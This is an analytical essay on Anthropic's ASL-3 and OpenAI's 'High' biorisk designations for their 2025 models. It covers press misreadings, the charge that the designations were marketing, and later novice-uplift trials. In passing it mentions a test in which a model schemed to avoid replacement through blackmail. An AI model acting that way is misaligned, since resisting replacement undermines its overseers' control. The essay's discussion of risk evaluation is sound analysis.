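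Publicity from a designation could make the models sound powerful and also make the company sound responsible, which matters to a bank or hospital deciding whose AI to trust. A developer does not need a designation to boast about capability alone. xAI advertised "expert-level" biology in its model card without claiming a high level of risk.

But companies also have good reasons unrelated to sales for publicising a designation. Users whose questions are blocked deserve an explanation. People who might find jailbreaks need to know that there is a reward for finding them. Anthropic wanted other developers to learn from its safeguards, and outsiders can hold a company to a safety level only if they know about it. xAI drew criticism when it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it is hardly fair to blame developers both for publishing their concerns and for withholding them.

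A critic would need to show that the companies sought more attention than these purposes required, or that they used the designations to ask for something. The TIME exclusive is the best candidate for excess attention, because Anthropic could have explained the safeguards to its users without it. But a company that thinks a danger is serious may also want the general public to know. Sacks's accusation would be an example of using the designations to ask for something if Anthropic had cited ASL-3 in its lobbying, but his post offered no evidence that it had.

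Anthropic's later approach to investors also bears on whether the designations were marketing. In October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, the company filed a prospectus, a legal document that sets out a company's finances and risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is not strong evidence of either belief or salesmanship, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. How much the company emphasized the danger is more revealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, tried to sound as normal as possible, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

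If Anthropic believed that fear attracted money, it had reason to emphasize the danger in its prospectus. Its restraint there suggests that it expected fear to deter investors. A suspicious reader could answer that Anthropic adjusts its message to its audience, alarming legislators and reassuring shareholders. The prospectus also came 17 months after Opus 4 and dealt with much broader dangers, so it is only indirect evidence about the designation.

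Both companies promoted their warnings and could expect to benefit from them. It is much less clear whether they issued them for that reason, and the motives were probably mixed. A press officer may have been pleased with the coverage of a decision that a safety researcher had made for other reasons.

### Do danger warnings sell AI models?

A warning could work as advertising even if nobody intended it to. Buyers cannot easily judge how capable a new model is, and they may treat a developer's concern as a sign of quality. They may find it more convincing than an ordinary boast because it sounds like an admission. The Stack's remark about marketing utility depends on an effect like this, but The Stack gave no sales figures or surveys to show that it exists.

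Anthropic's growth does not show whether the designations were marketing either. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, but it had also released a series of better models in those years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 label and Claude Sonnet 4 without it on the same day, but Opus 4 was also more capable and more expensive, so a difference in sales could have had several causes.

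An experiment could separate the effect of a precautionary designation from the effect of the capability it implies. Researchers could show business customers the same description of a model, add the designation for a random half of them, and ask everyone how capable they think the model is and what they would pay for it. A third group could read a plain statement that the model scores well on biology tests. If the designation raised people's estimates more than the plain statement did, the warning itself would be helping to sell the model. Researchers would also have to ask whether customers trust the model, since a customer might think it is more capable and still not want it.

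A warning that impresses a software company may also frighten a regulator. In June 2026, Anthropic's models went offline during a dispute with the US government. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed this largely to personality clashes and a government struggling to keep up with the technology, but it also reported that Anthropic had alarmed the Trump administration with its model's cyber capabilities. It is plausible that the 2025 designations worked as advertising, but supporting that claim requires evidence about what buyers did, not just the amount of press coverage.

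## Which of the developers' own words invited the two readings?

Axios reported that Claude Opus 4 was a "Level 3" model posing "significantly higher risk". This misdescribed Anthropic's May 2025 policy but was close to its September 2023 policy. Between the two, Anthropic had changed what its safety levels meant but kept their names. Some of the press's other mistakes echoed phrases from the companies' own documents, interviews and posts. The interpretation of the designations as marketing had less to do with particular phrases than with what the companies left out, such as any estimate of how likely the danger was.

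### How the meaning of ASL-3 changed

Anthropic tried to define the term in a footnote to the first version of its policy, in 2023. It intended names such as ASL-3 to "primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures", but also found it "colloquially useful" to speak of an "ASL-3 model", meaning one whose capabilities required those measures but not ASL-4 measures.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic mostly followed the colloquial use. The sentence it attached the footnote to defined ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe", which contradicted the footnote's definition of ASL-2 as a set of measures. On the next page, the company defined an ASL-3 model as one that would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. It also wrote, "we classify Claude 2 as ASL-2".

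Anthropic's announcement of the policy left the footnote out. In its four-entry "very abbreviated summary" of the levels, ASL-3 "refers to systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, or to systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, introduces the levels in almost the same words.

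This summary could account for several of the mistakes in 2025. It closely resembles Semafor's description of levels "reserved for" systems that make catastrophic misuse much more likely, and a reader who counts its entries gets a four-point scale. Its mention of autonomy may also have helped some reporters to connect ASL-3 with the blackmail test, since a model that schemes to avoid replacement sounds autonomous. Anthropic meant something narrower, the ability to replicate and survive without human help. Since October 2024, it had required more testing for models with that ability, but no longer automatically required stricter safeguards.

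Axios put the phrase "significantly higher risk" in quotation marks without naming a speaker or document, and neither 2023 definition of ASL-3 contains it. The nearest wording is in the 2023 policy, where Anthropic explained that ASL-2 models were too unreliable to present "a significantly elevated risk of actual harm". Axios may have taken the phrase from a chart or a briefing. It fits the old definition, under which a model belonged to ASL-3 because it was more dangerous.

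Anthropic encouraged the same inference by modelling its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which are rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Scientists usually know which germ they are handling when they choose a biosafety level, so anyone who hears that a laboratory works at the top level can reasonably guess that it holds something deadly. Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels were different because they concerned systems nobody had yet built. It did not add that, for the same reason, an AI model's level might be weaker evidence of danger than a laboratory's.

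Even one of Anthropic's co-founders used the term "ASL" in both senses. Mann (2024) told an audience of forecasters that it meant "the safety standards themselves, not the capability categories", and that "ASL-3 model" was informal shorthand. Moments later, he described the idea as sorting AI systems into levels "based on the capabilities they exhibit". He then said that Claude 3 had not crossed "into ASL-3 territory".

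Anthropic changed the definition of ASL in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the term "now refers to groups of technical and operational safeguards", whereas it "previously also referred to models". The company wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of to broad categories of model.

The same revision changed the burden of proof. Under the 2023 policy, a model required ASL-3 measures if it triggered tests that Anthropic had specified in advance. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, so a model could receive the ASL-3 label because Anthropic had failed to show it was safe. Anyone still thinking of the 2023 policy would assume that Opus 4 had triggered the tests.

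### The old meaning in the new documents

Seven months after the change, Anthropic still used the old sense in its system card for Claude Opus 4. It wrote about "ASL-3 capabilities" and "ASL-3 risks", and concluded from the planning trial that Sonnet 4 "does not meet the ASL-3 bar". ASL-3 now meant a set of protections, which can't have capabilities or be a bar that a model meets. The phrases are shorthand for the capabilities that call for ASL-3 protections, but a reader who doesn't know this will take ASL-3 for a level of danger. In its separate report on the safeguards, Anthropic likewise wrote about protecting "ASL-3 models".

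| Date | Where | What ASL-3 meant |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Footnote to the first policy | Mainly a set of measures; informally, a model that needs them |
| September 2023 | Main text of the first policy | Usually a kind of model |
| September 2023 | Announcement of the policy | Systems that raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some autonomy |
| June 2024 | Mann's talk | A set of measures, then a category of systems |
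| October 2024 | Revised policy | A set of measures |
| May 2025 | System card for Opus 4 | A set of measures, but also a level of capability or risk |
| May 2025 | Report on the safeguards | A set of measures, but also the models that need them |

One reader of Obsolete's article about the launch, who followed Anthropic closely, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that the company was treating as if it had.

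The difference mattered because the article argued that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise had come due if Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, but perhaps not if Anthropic was only taking precautions, and the reader asked whether the company had technically broken it. The article's subtitle described Opus 4 as "a model it classified as risky", although Anthropic had said it did not know. Anthropic's spokesperson could have replied that the model's status was undecided, but instead said that the 2023 policy was outdated.

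### Was ASL-3 "required"?

The May 2025 documents conflict most clearly over the word "required". Anthropic opened the system card's chapter on dangerous capabilities with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard" (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). But in the report on the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model".

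Both statements can be true because "required" has two meanings here. A rule can require a precaution before anyone knows whether the danger is real. For example, a hospital may require a patient with a suspected infection to stay in isolation until the test results arrive. An "isolation required" sign on the door is accurate, but most visitors will assume that the patient is infected.

Anthropic's policy worked in the same way. It required ASL-3 for any model that the company could not clear, including Opus 4, so the line in the system card was correct. In the safeguards report, Anthropic was asking whether the model's abilities were dangerous enough to need the protections, and it did not know. Read strictly as a statement about the policy, the report's sentence is less accurate than the system card's, because the policy already required ASL-3.

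In its launch announcement, Anthropic used "require" in two senses within a few paragraphs. It first said it was "required to implement" a higher standard if it had not determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. It then wrote that it did not know whether Opus 4's capabilities "actually require" that standard, with only the word "actually" to signal the change in meaning.

The policy has a similar gap. Its summary allows Anthropic to release a model only if the model's capabilities are far enough from the threshold, or if they "have surpassed" it and the company has put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Opus 4 did not clearly fit either description. The summary omits the words "as though", which Anthropic uses in the rule itself, so a reporter who looked up the conditions for an ASL-3 release would have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

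The policy also describes a capability threshold as "a trigger" for moving to a stricter standard, so Perrigo's headline about a model that "triggers" stricter safeguards used Anthropic's own term. But under the policy, a model triggers the stricter standard by reaching the threshold, and Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had reached it.

### "Treat as High" and "classified as High"

OpenAI's official statement on ChatGPT Agent was more careful. OpenAI wrote, "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability", and added that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. Treating a model as High capability is a decision about how to handle it, and a developer can make that decision without knowing whether the model meets the definition. The sentence also refers to the launch rather than the model, which makes it clearer that OpenAI was describing its own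 conduct.

OpenAI's staff instead wrote that they had "classified" the model. Boaz Barak called ChatGPT Agent "the first model we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk", and Keren Gu also wrote that OpenAI had "classified" it as High. To classify a model is to say what kind of model it is. Fortune was repeating the OpenAI researchers' own wording when it reported that the company had classified the product's biorisk capability as "high".

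Gu wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse" before any safety controls, "even if risk isn't certain". Her definition brings the meaning of "classified as" closer to "treated as", but it is looser than OpenAI's framework, in which a High model can meaningfully help a novice. "Could" is ambiguous in the same way as "might be capable" in TIME's first sentence.

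Later in the same thread, Gu contrasted OpenAI's current work with the time "before we reached High capability", which describes High as a level the company had reached. Gu had also repeated OpenAI's caveat about definitive evidence, which left the matter open, but someone who saw only the sentence about reaching High would have thought the matter settled.

The names of the labels also matter. ASL-3 is called a "safety level", which could suggest protections, but "High capability" refers to the ability itself. Even an accurate report that OpenAI was treating the model as High therefore has to use the words "high capability" before explaining that the company was unsure. The phrase "definitive evidence" leaves unclear how unsure the company was.

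### How Kaplan and Barak talked about risk

Jared Kaplan gave the most alarming quotation about Opus 4 and one of the clearest caveats in the same interview with Perrigo. He said that someone "could try to synthesize something like COVID" or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Kaplan hedged throughout the sentence. He said only that someone could try to synthesize a virus and that modeling suggests this "might be possible". But readers are more likely to remember the mention of COVID than the hedges. It is also unclear what "this" refers to. Kaplan probably meant that a novice might succeed with the model's help, but he did not say so there. Readers could take "modeling" to mean simulating an outbreak, whereas Anthropic's system card mentions a probabilistic model only for estimating how help in a test translates into help in the real world.

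He cautioned that Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The danger he had in mind was a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, using the model to make a far more destructive weapon. He added that the company felt the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". That statement was more informative than the ASL-3 label, because Anthropic's policy also allows precautions on models that are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold. Readers of his statement therefore had some reason to think the chance of danger was more than remote.

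Barak's post about ChatGPT Agent has a similar structure. He answered people who think that biological risk from AI "is not real" because models only repeat what a search engine would find. He wrote that this might have been true in 2024 but "is definitely not true today", and that "the risk is very real". He then admitted that OpenAI "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

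Kaplan and Barak used "risk" in different senses. For Kaplan, a model was risky if it had the dangerous capability, so he could not say whether Opus 4 was risky. Barak meant a serious possibility of harm, which can be real before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. A reader who uses the word as Kaplan did will take Barak's "very real" to mean that OpenAI had found the capability.

Barak's sentence worked as an answer to sceptics about the whole field as well as a comment on one product. Fortune quoted it in an article about the rating, where it naturally seemed to be about ChatGPT Agent. Barak had put the two subjects in adjacent sentences himself, so he was as responsible for the ambiguity as the magazine was.

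### What made the designations look like marketing

A sceptic could not fully check Anthropic's warning because Anthropic withheld some of the information. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that some thresholds and results from its CBRN tests were "sensitive" and that it would not publish them, although it gave its complete assessment to outside testing partners. The general definition of the threshold was public, but Anthropic's policy also mentions a list of specific capabilities that would call for stronger protections. Anthropic keeps that list secret and planned to share it only with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

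Neither company gave a probability that its model had crossed the threshold. But a year earlier, Anthropic's Mann had told an audience there was a 30% chance that Claude 3, with further fine-tuning and better prompts, could have met at least one of the company's criteria for CBRN risks. Anthropic left that model under ASL-2.

The figure is not directly comparable with the doubt about Opus 4. Anthropic designed its early tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, so a model that met one criterion might still have been unable to help a novice make a weapon. The 30% also depended on improvements that nobody had yet made to the model. Still, it shows that Anthropic could state its uncertainty as a number without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

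The figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, in the opening of its Opus 4 announcement, that clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks was not possible for the new model "in the way it was for every previous model". If there was a 30% chance that Claude 3 might have met a warning criterion, the risks had hardly been clearly ruled out for that model. Anthropic may have meant only that it had formally placed every earlier model below the threshold. But the sentence makes Opus 4 sound like a sharper break with the past than Mann's figure suggests, as one would expect of an advertisement.

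Some of Anthropic's other phrases could also sound like promotion. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "proactively decided" to use the stricter standard and that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Anthropic did choose to build the protections early. But once it could not rule out the risk, its own rule required it to apply them if it wanted to release the model, so it was presenting compliance with a rule as generosity. It also wrote that enabling a higher standard early "simplifies model releases", which is a sensible reason but a commercial one.

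The timing added to the suspicion, since Anthropic announced the safeguards on the day it began selling the model. Kaplan had also talked to Perrigo earlier in May, while the company was still finalizing its safety measures. Much of this timing has an innocent explanation. Anthropic's policy required it to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it released a model, though not to give a magazine interview.

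### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic also gave two explanations of why Opus 4 had the stricter safeguards. In the report on the safeguards, it described a choice made before it had assessed the model, writing that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 it had "decided that we would preemptively implement enhanced protections" for its next most advanced model. In the system card, it attributed the choice to the results of the assessment, writing that it could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities, "which led to our precautionary decision".

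The announcement does not settle the question. In it, Anthropic wrote that when it launched Sonnet 3.7, it had "anticipated that we might do this," which is weaker than having decided to do it. It then said it had made the decision "in the lead up to" releasing Opus 4.

One way to test whether the explanations conflict is to ask what Anthropic would have done if Opus 4 had passed every test comfortably. If it would have used ASL-3 anyway, the results made no difference and the system card is misleading. If it would have gone back to ASL-2, the earlier decision was a plan for handling doubt, and ASL-3 stayed in place because the test results left room for doubt.

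The documents give some support to both answers. Anthropic had planned to apply the protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary", which covers a model whose status is unclear, but not obviously one that Anthropic has shown to be safe. It also said it might switch the protections off if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. On the other hand, it wanted experience running the safeguards on a real product, which it could also have gained with a model that had passed.

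The explanations are therefore compatible, but they have different implications. A failure to rule out a danger is weak evidence that the danger exists. A decision that Anthropic made before testing the model is evidence of how the company expected its models to develop, but not of what this one could do. Anthropic gave both reasons without saying how much each had counted, which made it harder for readers to judge what the label revealed about Opus 4.

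The advance decision also made Anthropic easier to criticize, because it looks as if the company had planned the warning before it had anything to warn about. But Anthropic could not have built more than 100 security controls and a new set of classifiers in the weeks between the last test and the launch. A developer that starts work on safeguards only after seeing test results will either delay the model or release it without them.

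### What happened to "provisional"

Anthropic called its decision "provisional" in both the announcement and the system card. It promised to keep evaluating Opus 4, but did not give a date for a final decision, name the tests that would settle the matter, or say what result would be good enough.

The policy did not set a target date for revisiting a precautionary decision either. Anthropic aimed to finish a model's main assessment within about a month of finding that the model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It also promised to review the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review covers whether the safeguards are still suitable, and the company can complete it without deciding whether a particular model needs them.

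Anthropic does not appear to have settled the question in public. The May 2026 version of its log of policy changes and decisions, published a year after the launch, contains no final decision on Opus 4. The log has no entries between May 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic does sometimes use it for decisions about a single model, as in February 2026, when it announced there that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The Opus 4 system card also lists corrections, but the entries from July and September 2025 concern footnotes, formatting and some wrong figures in a coding test.

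Anthropic has not explained why, but it is most likely because the question stopped mattering to the company. As Anthropic had warned, models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold, and by the time a verdict on Opus 4 was ready, newer and more capable models would have needed verdicts too. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to later models, so clearing Opus 4 would have saved it little work. In February 2026 it completely rewrote the policy, and the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix called "Notes on ASLs".

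Leaving the question open still allowed both readings to persist. Readers who had taken ASL-3 as proof never saw Anthropic withdraw it, and could treat the lack of news as confirmation. Those who suspected marketing could point out that the company had announced its doubt but never an answer. A short note saying that Anthropic had stopped investigating, and why, would have addressed both.

### The developers' defence

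Both companies can fairly reply that they stated their uncertainty where people would see it, in the opening section of their main statements. Anthropic put the caveat in the second paragraph of its announcement, beginning with "To be clear", and repeated it in the abstract of its report on the safeguards. OpenAI put its caveat in the sentence right after the one announcing the designation.

The system card for Opus 4 is the exception. In its abstract, Anthropic stated that it had decided to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, but did not mention that it was unsure about Opus 4. That caveat first appears on the tenth page and again on page 88, where the line about "required" safeguards is at the top and the word "precautionary" is in the last paragraph. A reporter who opened the document at that chapter and read only the top of the page would have wrongly thought that Anthropic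 was sure about Opus 4.

The developers could also argue that any short phrase would have been open to misreading. If Anthropic had written that it had "found no proof" of a dangerous capability, some outlets would have reported that the model was harmless. Crouse came close to saying so when she wrote that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold. The company had to tell the public both that it was worried and that it did not know whether the model had the capability, and a reporter can easily leave out either point.

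Anthropic had strong reasons for some of its secrecy. A list of the capabilities that worry biosecurity experts would show an attacker which steps are hardest and where a model might help. Anthropic declined to describe the attacks it was most concerned about "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". Outside testers with access to the full assessment could still check the company's reasoning, although the public had to trust them to speak up if they disagreed.

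Secrecy does not explain the other omissions. A date for reviewing the decision would not have helped a terrorist. A very high probability might have encouraged one, but Anthropic had already said publicly that it could not rule out the danger, and its chief scientist had mentioned COVID. A better excuse for leaving out the probability is that the tests could not support one, and journalists might have quoted a guess of, say, 20% as if it were a measurement. Even so, Anthropic could have given a wide range.

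### Wording or reporting?

Reporters wrote both accurate and inaccurate articles from the same documents, so the wording alone cannot explain the mistakes. NBC DFW and RTTNews kept Anthropic's caveat in short news reports, and Transformer quoted OpenAI's in full. The companies' wording had more influence on which mistakes reporters made than on whether they made them. Reporters who left out the caveat needed another way to explain the label, and the companies had supplied several simple but wrong explanations.

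| What the press reported | Nearest wording from the developer | Main source of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 was at "Level 3" and posed "significantly higher risk" (Axios) | The 2023 definition of ASL-3 as systems that raise the risk | Both |
| ASL-3 was "reserved for" more dangerous systems (Semafor) | The same definition | Anthropic's wording |
| OpenAI had "classified" ChatGPT Agent's capability as high (Fortune) | Barak's and Gu's posts | OpenAI's wording |
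| ChatGPT Agent "has the ability" to aid bioweapon development (Fortune's headline) | Barak's "the risk is very real" | Reporting |
| Blackmail led to ASL-3 (Fox Business) | Nothing in the 2025 documents | Reporting |

The attributions in the last column are judgments, since the reporters did not say where they found their phrases. They suggest that reporters deserve most of the blame for the designations being read as proof of weapons capability. The caveats were easy to find, and a journalist who calls a model dangerous should check whether its developer has said so. But Anthropic also deserves a substantial share. By October 2024 it had noticed that it was using one name for both a set of safeguards and a kind of model, yet seven months later it was still writing about "ASL-3 capabilities" in the document reporters were most likely to consult. OpenAI's share is smaller, because its official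 statement was clear and the looser wording came from staff on social media.

The developers bear more of the responsibility for the reading as marketing. Even careful reporters could not have supplied the missing probability or a date for the final decision on Opus 4, and only Anthropic could have explained how its two reasons fitted together. These gaps gave people good reason to ask whether the warnings were self-serving, but not to conclude that the companies had invented the danger. A developer that sincerely feared its model might have left out the same things because it was cautious, rushed or had nothing firm to say.

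## Did later tests bear the designations out?

Anthropic never published a final conclusion on whether Claude Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, so readers have to rely on later evidence. In biology, the best evidence comes from one large laboratory trial and Anthropic's tests of newer models. In cybersecurity, where a test can run on a simulated network in a day or two, outsiders have checked similar warnings within months.

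### Novices in the laboratory

Written tests don't measure practical work, which is where sceptics expect novices to fail. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. But even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement, and with only eight participants the pilot could have detected only an enormous effect. The company took the results as a hint that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. It then co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit.

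*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came out nine months after the release of Opus 4. It reports a study of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The models included Claude Opus 4 from the first day and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, which OpenAI had also treated as High. The paper does not list ChatGPT Agent among them.

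The researchers set five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

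People with models did slightly better on other measures. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models. The gap just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but this is weak evidence because they had compared several tasks. People with models were also more likely to complete a given step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

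Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes "a positive trend".

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

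### How much does the null result rule out?

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Hong and colleagues calculated how likely a trial like theirs would be to detect a real effect. If models doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have a 36% chance of detecting this. If models tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the chance of detection would be 73%. A null result would therefore occur 64% of the time if models double the odds, 27% of the time if they triple them, and about 95% of the time if they make no difference. Someone who had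 thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should now put the chance of a doubling at 0.64/(0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

The study provides even less evidence about Opus 4 in particular, because participants switched freely between models from three companies. The conditions also differed from those in Anthropic's capability threshold, which considers attackers with up to a year. Participants had 156 hours at most and could not study the subject at home. Many used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In other ways, participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into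 separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A clearly positive result would not have settled the matter either. It would have made Anthropic's worry more plausible by removing one of the sceptics' best arguments, that any novice would fail for lack of practical skill. But it could not have shown which model was responsible for the improvement, or that a novice could equip a laboratory unnoticed and complete the whole process. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which gives a sense of the gap between laboratory help and actual harm.

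Still, the null result counts against reading the designation as proof of capability. If Opus 4 had clearly been able to get a novice through such work, two months of access should have produced more than four successes among 77 people. But Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule the capability out, and the trial does not contradict that claim, because a range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both models that slightly hinder novices and models that more than double their chances.

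### Why did models help more on paper?

A trial of computer-based biology tasks, published in the same month, had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Results from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three.

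The same contrast appears between Anthropic's planning trial, in which people with Opus 4 wrote much better plans, and the laboratory trial. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors recalled that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants with AI access could use o3, yet about 95% of them failed to complete the central tasks.

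Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the questions in such tests and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Zhang's results partly support this, because models alone often did better than novices using them. The other likely reason is that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which would explain the popularity of YouTube. A better model might overcome the first difficulty by prompting the novice with the right questions, but it would help less with skills that are easier to learn by watching.

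Anthropic and OpenAI relied almost entirely on written and computer-based tests for their 2025 designations. Those tests gave the companies good reason to worry, but the laboratory trial suggests that such tests overstate how much a novice gains in practice.

### What Anthropic found in its 2026 models

Anthropic's later models did better on its biological tests. The company has replaced its CBRN-3 threshold with CB-1, which covers helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

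In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

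The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days to spend their 16 hours, while the others had three. That may be why the newer Opus 4.6 appeared to do worse than Opus 4.5. The participants were also trained biologists, so the trial did not directly measure how much a novice would gain.

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview the two long virology tasks on which Opus 4 had scored 0.83 and 0.72. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. If Anthropic listed the tasks in the same order both times, a much more capable model did no better on the first task than Opus 4 had 11 months earlier, which is a reason not to give much weight to Opus 4's 0.83. Anthropic had also changed how it described the 0.80 threshold. In 2025, a score above 0.80 was supposed to show that a model had the dangerous capability, but in 2026 Anthropic called the threshold a "benchmark of notable capability".

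More than a dozen experts also questioned Mythos Preview, and their median score for uplift was 2 out of 4, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time. Under Anthropic's scheme, a median of 2 is a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability, but the company wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether the model had passed the threshold. It explained elsewhere in the system card that it may analyse such questions in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is practical, but it allows a company to apply safeguards for years without finding out whether a particular model needed them.

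Over the following months, Anthropic became more definite.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's position on the novice threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed it |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Hard to be confident" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "We treat the model as having" the capability |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "We judge that the model has" the capability |

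The June wording, in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, resembles OpenAI's decision to "treat" ChatGPT Agent as High. In August, Anthropic went further, writing that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could provide significant uplift to a malicious actor. In its September system card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, a judgment it held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic therefore now says that a model has crossed the threshold for helping novices with known weapons. The restrictions continue under two names for the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public can use it as Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and approved organisations can use it as Mythos.

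Outsiders cannot easily check these judgments. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depended mostly on human testers, possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. The thresholds are also open to interpretation. Anthropic admitted in April that on a very literal reading of CB-2, many models already gave experts "significant help" by making them more productive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated version of that threshold. CB-1 also requires that a model be able to "significantly help", so Anthropic's verdict on it depends partly on what the company counts as significant.

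The September verdict does not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold 16 months earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic was still unsure whether Mythos Preview had crossed it, and if each new flagship model is at least as capable as the last, Opus 4 was no more likely to have done so. The later results do support Anthropic's 2025 forecast that its models were heading towards the threshold, and its decision to have the safeguards ready early.

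### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its cybersecurity capabilities. The decision revived the argument about marketing. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October, complained again on the podcast *All-In* that the company habitually sold through fear, but he accepted that the cyber concern was more legitimate. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya thought the decision was mostly theatre, while the investor Brad Gerstner credited Anthropic with regulating itself.

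Sacks's two points are compatible, since a true warning can also be good publicity. But because he concedes that the findings look real, he can't dismiss the warning as empty.

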